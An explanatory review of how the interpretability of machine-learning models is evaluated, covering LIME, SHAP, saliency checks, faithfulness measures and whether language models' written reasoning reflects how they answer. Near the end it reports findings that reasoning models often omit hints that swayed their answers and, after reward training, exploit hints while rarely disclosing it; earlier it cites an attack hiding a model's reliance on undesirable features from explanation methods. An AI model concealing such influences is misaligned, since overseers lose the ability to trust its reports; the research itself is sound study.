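# Evaluating the interpretability of machine-learning models: fairness, privacy, generalisability, causality and trust

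## What it means to evaluate interpretability

Interpretability is how well people can understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to data instead of writing by hand. They supply examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs closely match those answers. Developers then usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. Evaluating interpretability means testing whether an explanation of the model gives people the understanding they wanted.

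A model can be accurate on held-out data and still have serious faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. They then used LIME, their explanation method, to see which words drove individual outputs. These words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those carried the atheism label. Such a word is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the data but has no relevant connection to the task. A model that relies on one has learned a *shortcut*. The held-out posts contained the same quirks as the training posts, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

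*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". An *explanation* is any account of why a model gave an output, whether it comes from a separate method, the model itself, or a structure simple enough to read.

This definition depends on human understanding, so evaluators must eventually find out what people understood. Other definitions use different criteria. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as a feature of the model's form, independent of the data and domain knowledge. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) start from what an analyst learns about the world. They ask that the model fit the data, that the explanation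 capture what the model learned, and that the result matter to a particular audience. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the user. No single definition has been settled on, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for calling a model interpretable as an open question.

### The argument from incompleteness

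Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the premise that developers cannot fully specify some of their aims in the objective, the quantity that training optimises. Nobody can list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail. A bank may want a fair loan model but be unable to express fairness as a formula, or may overlook a bias until it appears in the model's output. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. A scientist wants knowledge, which has no complete definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's location, for example, whereas an aim missing from the objective produces an unquantified bias.

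The second premise is that an explanation shows the reasoning behind an output. The third is that a person who sees the reasoning can judge whether it is sound with respect to the unwritten aim. If all three hold, people can use explanations to check for things the accuracy score leaves out.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the argument with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a choice of gender here, and the masculine is valid, so no error appears in the output. The model may have used the masculine as a grammatical default or because the training data linked doctors with men. Only the second would be a bias, and telling them apart requires knowing how the model arrived at the word.

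Each premise can fail. The first fails when researchers formalise an aim. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that researchers have advanced work on fairness and privacy through formal definitions, without needing interpretability.

The second premise is the most contested. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation can never match a complicated model completely, because if it did, people could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. How accurately an explanation describes what the model does is called its *faithfulness*. Looking inside the model does not guarantee it. Lee and colleagues imagine data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds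 to doctors in such data might equally be responding to men, and only examples of female doctors or of men who are not doctors could show which.

As for the third premise, people may accept bad reasoning that looks good. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised discrimination. An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it looks, which is not evidence that it is faithful.

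The same argument implies that some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give two grounds: mistakes have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The second ground requires a track record, so it does not apply to a new system or to an old one in a new setting.

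### Five qualities and two questions

The aims that people most often hope to check have short definitions in Doshi-Velez and Kim:

- Fairness means that protected groups do not suffer discrimination, whether the data name the groups explicitly or not.
- Privacy means that the method protects sensitive information in the data.
- Robustness, which they pair with reliability, means that performance stays at a certain level when inputs or parameters vary.
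- Causality means that the change in output which the model predicts after a perturbation will also occur in the real system.
- Trust means that the system has the confidence of its human users.

Trust differs from fairness, privacy, generalisability and causality because it describes the users, who can have confidence in a poor system. The more useful target is *appropriate reliance*, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

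For each of these qualities, we can ask whether an explanation can show if the model has it, and whether the explanation itself has it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) draws this distinction for trust. People use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, but it is not obvious that the explanations deserve trust, and the paper finds several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output. The distinction also applies to privacy and fairness. Explaining a diagnostic model's output by showing the most similar earlier patients helps the doctor but may expose those patients' records. An explanation method might describe a loan model accurately for one group of applicants and badly for another. On stability, Murdoch and colleagues argue that nobody should interpret parts of a model that change under small, reasonable changes to the data or the model.

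### Kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which for an image consists of the values $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$, the rate at which the model's score $h_k$ for class $k$ changes as the pixel at $(a,b)$ changes. A saliency map plots these values over the image, with the most influential pixels brightest. Lipton cautions that the map is strictly local, since moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

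LIME works by experiment. It switches off random parts of the input (deleting words, or greying out patches of an image), records the model's output on each altered copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. In symbols, it chooses

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the original model, $g$ a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, $\pi_x$ the weighting by closeness, $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ near the input, and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, Ribeiro and colleagues picture an explanation in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

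SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The attribution to feature $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which one could add the features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. One of their examples is a sickness score that equals 2 if a patient has both fever and cough, 5 if only one, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, starting from a score of 0, fever adds 5 if it is added first and subtracts 3 if it is added after cough, so its attribution is the average, $(5-3)/2=1$. Cough also gets 1, and the two attributions sum to the score of 2.

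Lundberg and Lee proved that only this rule satisfies three conditions: attributions add up to the output, absent features get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. The proof takes $v$ as fixed, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of $v$, which amounts to deciding what it means for a feature to be missing, remains open and affects the result.

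A *rationale* is the part of the input selected as the basis for an output. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes it as a short piece of text that is enough to justify the prediction. In a beer review, the words "smells of coffee and roasted malt" could be the rationale for the smell rating.

Explanations in terms of pixels or single words often don't suit people. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept by example instead. To test for stripes, the user collects striped images and random ones, feeds both into the network and trains a linear classifier to separate the resulting activations, the values inside one of its layers. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the *concept vector*. The method then computes the share of zebra images for which moving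 the activations slightly in that direction raises the "zebra" score. Random images also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistent. They found that stripes were important for zebras and red for fire engines. *FastCAV* (2025) found both links again with a faster way of computing the vectors.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a nearby input that would have received a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it if the income were £45,000. The applicant learns something to act on or contest, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

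Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that nobody specified in advance. Lee and colleagues describe a second network that takes a language model's activations, rewrites them as a longer list of numbers of which only a few are active at once, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) mentions features that respond to programming text and to arithmetic. The features have no labels, so researchers infer each one's meaning from the texts that activate it. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), even an accurate label does not establish what changes in the model's computation when the feature switches on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that features may improve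 a classifier without establishing what the original model computes.

A language model can also write out its reasoning. Asked whether 91 is prime, it may write that 7 times 13 is 91 and then answer no. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes an early technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user supplies worked explanations with the example answers. The model then explains its own answer too, which can improve the answer. This improvement doesn't show that the text describes the computation behind the answer.

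Finally, some models are simple enough to read, so they need no separate explanation. Rudin presents a complete model for predicting rearrest within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no rearrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors.

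### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In the most demanding kind, which they call application-grounded, the intended users do the real task with the explanation in front of them. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. The proper baseline is how much human-written explanations help on the same task. These studies take experts' time and need careful design to exclude other influences, but they give the strongest evidence because they directly measure whether the explanation serves its purpose. Even so, a result from doctors may not apply to loan officers.

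Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Laypeople can take part, so studies are larger and cheaper. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Success at predicting outputs on other inputs is called *simulatability*. Lundberg and Lee ran a broadly human-grounded test in which they asked 30 people to divide the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested, which supports the claim that SHAP matches human intuitions about credit. But the participants already understood the two-symptom rule, so the study could not show that SHAP helps anyone with a model they do not understand.

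The third kind, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no experiments on people. The researcher computes a *proxy measure*, such as the number of rules in a model or of features in an explanation. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) compared rationales extracted from beer reviews with sentences that annotators had marked for each aspect, and found that 80% to 96% of the extracted text concerned the right aspect. This comparison did not test whether the extracted text helps a reader spot a bad prediction. Proxy measures are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and they suit immature methods and settings where experiments on people would be unethical.

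A proxy is therefore only as good as the human studies behind it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for classes of model that such studies have already validated. Sparsity, the use of few features, is a popular proxy, but Rudin observes that it is a useful measure in only some domains. Which proxies suit which applications was an open problem in 2017, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to study it by scoring many methods on many real tasks.

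### Does "interpretability" name one thing?

Lipton argues that "interpretability" does not refer to a single thing. People who ask for it may want grounds for trust, hypotheses about causes, assurance that a model will work in new conditions, information for a decision, or evidence of fairness. They also have different properties in mind. Some concern transparency, or how the model works: whether a person could step through the whole calculation, whether each part has a meaning, and whether the training procedure behaves predictably. Others concern explanations added afterwards, which may be informative without revealing how the model works.

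In practice, a model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model gives each feature a single weight, which is why many researchers call such models interpretable, but one with thousands of features may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. Whether linear models are interpretable therefore depends on which property is meant.

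Doshi-Velez and Kim reply that each claim should be tested at the level at which it is made. A claim that an explanation helps doctors catch errors calls for an experiment with doctors, or at least a closely related task. Counting rules is enough to test a claim that an algorithm finds shorter rule lists. Lipton similarly asks researchers to fix a definition, state the objective, and show that the method meets it. This seems right, but it concedes the main point, since the statement that a model "is interpretable" still can't be tested on its own.

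Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 185 claims about model internals with the methods used to support them. The wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support, as when researchers show that a concept can be read from a model's activations and then report that the model "encodes" it. A language model did the primary annotation. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure is about wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

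Lee and colleagues hold that the claims of interpretability methods should be refutable, reproducible, and able to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. None of the four families of method they assessed, including sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three requirements, and attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each part of its input, meet none.

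## Does an explanation describe the model?

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. If the newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting", a faithful explanation must include it, even if it looks absurd. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, write that a sentence in ordinary language is usually easier to understand than a list of weighted words but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely. They also report that there is no consensus on how to measure interpretability, and studies of attention maps reached conflicting conclusions because they used different measures.

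An explanation that is faithful to the model can also mislead people about the world. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from two sensors, one that records the quantity plus electrical noise and one that records only the noise. The best model subtracts the noise reading, so it relies on a variable that has no statistical connection to the quantity. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such variables suppressors and reports that LIME, SHAP and several other popular methods give them importance. These explanations describe the model correctly, but they would mislead a scientist looking for variables connected to the quantity.

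### Randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that, at a minimum, an explanation of a network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the parameters with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout.

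In another check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their correct labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit in pictures of handwritten numbers. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. People find these maps convincing because they would look at an object's outline themselves.

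Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. Its map still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. When the comparison included signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

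*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the original check also depends on the data. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the correct object and produced visibly different maps for a random network. When an image contains a single object on an empty background, a correct map may look like a drawing of the object's edges, so a method can fail the original check without being wrong about the trained model. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can change with the model and still be inaccurate.

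### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers test an explanation's accuracy more directly by altering the input and comparing the model's response with what the explanation implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures of this kind. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class.

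*Infidelity* applies to feature attributions. The evaluator subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and computes

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-(s(x)-s(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The product $\phi\cdot I$ is the drop in score that the attribution $\phi$ predicts, and $s(x)-s(x-I)$ is the drop that occurs. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower values are better.

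The other two apply to a rationale $R$. *Sufficiency* is the drop in score when the evaluator keeps only the rationale, and *comprehensiveness* is the drop when the evaluator removes it:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A good rationale has a low sufficiency value, because it should support the output on its own, and a high comprehensiveness value, because removing it should weaken support for the output.

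These measures can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose a lender scores applications on three features, each present (1) or absent (0). Features 1 and 2 are a payslip and a tax return, either of which proves a steady income. Feature 3 is a good repayment record, which helps only if the applicant has proved an income:

$$s(x)=0.1+0.4\,(x_1\ \text{or}\ x_2)+0.4\,(x_1\ \text{or}\ x_2)\,x_3.$$

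An applicant with all three scores 0.9. Compare a rationale consisting of the payslip with one consisting of the repayment record:

| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} payslip | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {3} repayment record | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The payslip does better on sufficiency because it produces much of the score on its own. The repayment record does better on comprehensiveness because nothing can replace it, whereas the tax return can replace a missing payslip. Both results are correct, and which rationale is more faithful depends on whether a rationale is meant to show what was enough for the score or what was needed for it.

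Which of two explanations has the lower infidelity can depend on the perturbations used. Starting from an empty application, SHAP divides the 0.8-point rise in the score equally among the repayment record, payslip and tax return, giving each about 0.27. A second attribution gives 0.4 to the repayment record and nothing to the other two. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the second attribution predicts every drop exactly and has an infidelity of 0, against about 0.05 for SHAP. If the evaluator removes the payslip and tax return together, the score falls by 0.8. SHAP predicts a fall of 0.53 and the second attribution predicts none, so SHAP has the smaller squared error, 0.07 against 0.64.

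Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. In their example, as in the lender's model, adding a feature never lowers the score, so the reversals do not require an unusual model.

### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

The lender's model routinely processes incomplete applications, but an image classifier was probably never trained on photographs with thousands of grey pixels scattered over them. If its score drops, the evaluator cannot tell whether the missing pixels mattered or the altered image was too unlike the training images.

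Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived the deletion, but the original network could not use it.

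Their solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), makes this retraining part of the test. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The evaluator replaces the top-ranked fraction with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and compared every method with a random choice of pixels.

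Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients did no better than random. Two methods that combine attributions from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared values, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the values. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the values without squaring them, did worse than a single attribution.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network ROAR tests is no longer the one that the attributions describe. This matters in their own artificial example, where four of 16 features carried information about the label and all 16 shared a common source of noise. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to go, which they count as a success for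 ROAR. However, a least-squares model fitted to such data generally does use the twelve features, because they record the shared noise and allow the model to subtract it. Deletion without retraining had therefore detected a real dependence of the original model, whereas ROAR measured how much a new model could learn from the remaining features.

Later work found that ROAR scores also depend on how the deleted pixels are arranged. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph in a dataset. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a solid rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so scattered deletions leave most of the picture recoverable. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so it would score the rectangle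 higher even though neither method used any information about a model.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A good ROAR score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a map describes the model.

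Other replies change how the evaluator removes features. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several. ROAD, a successor to ROAR, showed that the outline of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. Instead of retraining, it fills in the missing pixels from their surroundings. Two other methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, try to make the evaluation robust to unfamiliar inputs. The paper's own method generates a version of the input without the content in question and compares the result with an equal number of random deletions. But ROAD, like ROAR, favours compact shapes. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

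The choice of replacement is also a problem, because it can greatly change the ranking of attribution methods. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) showed this by evaluating more than 15 methods on an image classifier, with the deleted pixels replaced by black, the average colour, noise, shuffled pixels and other substitutes.

They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Suppose one feature has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting the first to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second matters more. But noise of the same size moves the score three times as far when added to the first. The best attribution is therefore weight times value when features are set to zero, and the weight alone when noise is added.

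Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes the information and keeps the image realistic, but no existing replacement they tested did both. Their classifier made confident predictions even for images that contained only the replacement. They also looked at the insertion test, which starts with an empty image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from images very unlike ordinary data. Their proposed replacement, an image optimised so that one of the model's late layers shows no activity, improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image realistic.

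Unrealistic inputs also make deception possible. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) cites an attack in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features from explanation methods that use unrealistic inputs, by changing the model's behaviour only on such inputs. The paper rejects deletion-based measures as unreliable.

### How far the measures agree in practice

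The most recent broad comparison, *DocXEval* (2026), ranks attribution methods for models that interpret documents from text and images, and checks whether different faithfulness measures produce the same ranking. One measure, sensitivity-n, compares the summed attributions of groups of features with the drop in score after removing them. Its correlations with other faithfulness measures were moderate, around 0.5 to 0.65. Two measures correlated with none of the others and also failed to distinguish reliably between the methods, so a ranking based on either could be mostly noise.

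Measures of plausibility and faithfulness can favour different methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tests plausibility with the pointing game, which checks whether the most highlighted spot falls on the object that people have labelled. LIME scored 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the network, and 0.56 for plain gradients. On pixel flipping, a deletion test of faithfulness in which lower is better, LRP scored 4.43, while LIME scored 5.99, about as badly as plain gradients at 5.91.

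The same method can also do well on one dataset and poorly on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations across groups of models with similar accuracy. The rank correlation between SHAP's attributions and the models' responses averaged 0.63 on California house prices, but only 0.29 on wine quality, where the 11 chemical measurements correlate with one another. Random attributions score about 0, so SHAP's attributions for the wine models were somewhat informative, but not enough to trust their full ordering of the features.

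Developers can also optimise an explanation for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that adjusts attributions to score well on insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable if the curves measure what the user wants to know, but they are then no longer independent evidence for the method. The paper's evaluation uses two kinds of perturbation because the choice of perturbation affects the scores.

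### Is faithfulness incompletely specified?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement comes from the concept of faithfulness. They write each measure in a common form,

$$\mathrm{Faith}_\Sigma(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr],$$

which has three components. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. They show that eight existing measures fit this form without any change in how they rank explanations:

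| Measure | Alteration to the input | What counts in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The attribution predicts the change in score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of features | Summed attributions track the drops in score |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | The score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturb features in ranked order | The score falls quickly |
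| Prediction gap, important features | Disturb the top-ranked features | The score changes in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | The score stays high |
| Insertion | Restore features in ranked order | The score recovers quickly |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Disturb all but the top-ranked features | The score stays the same |

Faithfulness correlation combines its results by computing a correlation. The other seven take an average.

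Shanklin and colleagues argue that these eight measures share a standard for how accurately an explanation describes a model, since all eight use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But each measure defines its own quantity, so the differences between them are not errors in measuring the same thing.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement for explanations to be faithful is not fully specified. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a highlighted word or a number beside a feature does not make one on its own. The explanation's purpose has to determine what it claims, as they illustrate with the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit.

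The lender's model above supports this argument. Its scores are exact and incomplete applications are ordinary inputs, so the disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot come from noise or unrealistic data, and better measurement would not remove it.

An experiment on a language model's internals also supports it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder with the effects of changing each feature's activity. The correlation was 0.26 for how much each feature mattered and about zero (−0.05) for whether it pushed the output up or down. SHAP was thus modestly faithful if its attributions are read as showing only importance, but unfaithful if they are also read as showing direction.

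The case against rival standards is weaker, because the framework's choice of measures partly produces the agreement. It admits only measures that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, which excludes ROAR, because it trains a new model, and tests of the model's internal workings. Lee and colleagues describe a different standard in research on model internals, where a method counts as faithful if it finds features causally linked to a behaviour. Researchers check this by intervening on the model's components. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, where it holds. Across the wider field, people seem to disagree about what an explanation should be accurate about.

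A measurement can be wrong even when the question is incompletely specified. In Picard and colleagues' linear model, replacing deleted inputs with zero or with noise answers two different, legitimate questions. But if a classifier confidently recognises objects in an image made only of the replacement, the deletion did not remove all the evidence, which is an error whatever the question. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement may be either a legitimate choice of question or a source of error.

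An evaluator should state what the explanation is meant to show, choose a measure that tests whether it does, and then check that the measure works on the model being explained. The order matters because an evaluator who chooses a measure after seeing the scores can pick one that favours particular methods. Picard and colleagues warn that evaluators can choose a replacement for the same purpose.

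### What feature attributions cannot settle

An attribution may be unable to support even a precise claim. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a reference input, or its average output over several reference inputs. It is *linear* if, when a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

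Under these assumptions, attributions can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the model behaves near the input, because models that behave in opposite ways there can have identical attributions. If someone uses attributions to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output, the theorem shows that in the worst case their rule does no better than random guessing, which detects real increases exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

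Suppose a credit model's only feature is income, and it gives a score of 0.2 for £20,000 and 0.6 for £30,000. If £20,000 is the reference, completeness requires an attribution of 0.4 for an applicant who earns £30,000. The score may still be rising with income at £30,000, or it may have peaked at £27,000 and be falling. The attribution is 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score.

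*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluators sometimes test faithfulness by measuring how closely the attributions add up to the change in output. Any complete method passes this test automatically, but the theorem shows that passing guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour near the input.

The theorem describes what can happen, so it does not imply that SHAP misleads on every network. It also leaves several approaches open. A plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly gives the direction in which the output moves for very small changes. In a linear model with one feature, a complete attribution does reveal the slope, because the slope is the same everywhere. Someone with a specific question can often answer it by running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. For example, the lender can enter an income of £31,000 to see whether another £1,000 would raise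 the applicant's score.

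## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to write a long one. The text looks like an explanation of the answer because it is in ordinary language and usually leads to that answer.

A language model's written reasoning may not be faithful to how it reached its answer. The model generates text one short piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it, so the answer can draw directly on the question, regardless of the reasoning in between. For example, if a model's training data often stated that 91 is not prime, the model may be certain to answer "no" to "Is 91 prime?" before it writes that 7 times 13 is 91. In that case, the factorisation is correct but did not produce the answer.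 The reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer, such as a remark in the prompt about what the user believes.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for faithful reasoning. The reasoning should be enough to lead to the answer (sufficiency), the answer should depend on it (necessity), and it should include whatever in the prompt influenced the answer (completeness). Reasoning can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, an answer may depend on the written steps even though they omit part of the prompt that influenced it. Researchers test completeness mainly by adding a hint to the question, and necessity by altering the reasoning.

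### The hint test

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The evaluator asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the evaluator counts the hint as an influence and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

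Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After the evaluator adds hints, the model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions, and its written reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%.

However, some answers change by chance when a model meets a question twice. Suppose another 10 answers move to an option that is neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so chance sends about five answers to each. It probably sent about five to the hinted option too, which leaves 25 changes that the hint caused. If the reasoning behind the chance changes never mentions the hint, the corrected rate is

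$$\frac{m}{s-\dfrac{o}{k-2}}=\frac{12}{30-\dfrac{10}{2}}=48\%,$$

where $m$ is the number of acknowledged changes, $s$ the number of changes to the hinted option, $o$ the number of changes to other options, and $k$ the number of options. The correction assumes that chance changes spread evenly, which is wrong if one option is especially tempting. Asking the original question several times measures chance changes more directly.

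Young makes no such correction, so the study's disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. The models were set to always output the most probable next piece of text, which limits chance changes but does not rule them out.

### How often models disclose a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their prompts included worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model's answer followed the bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation that did not mention the bias, according to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

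Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise with reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Rewarding models for correct answers during training improved disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. Where such training made models exploit hints more, their reasoning revealed this less than 2% of the time.

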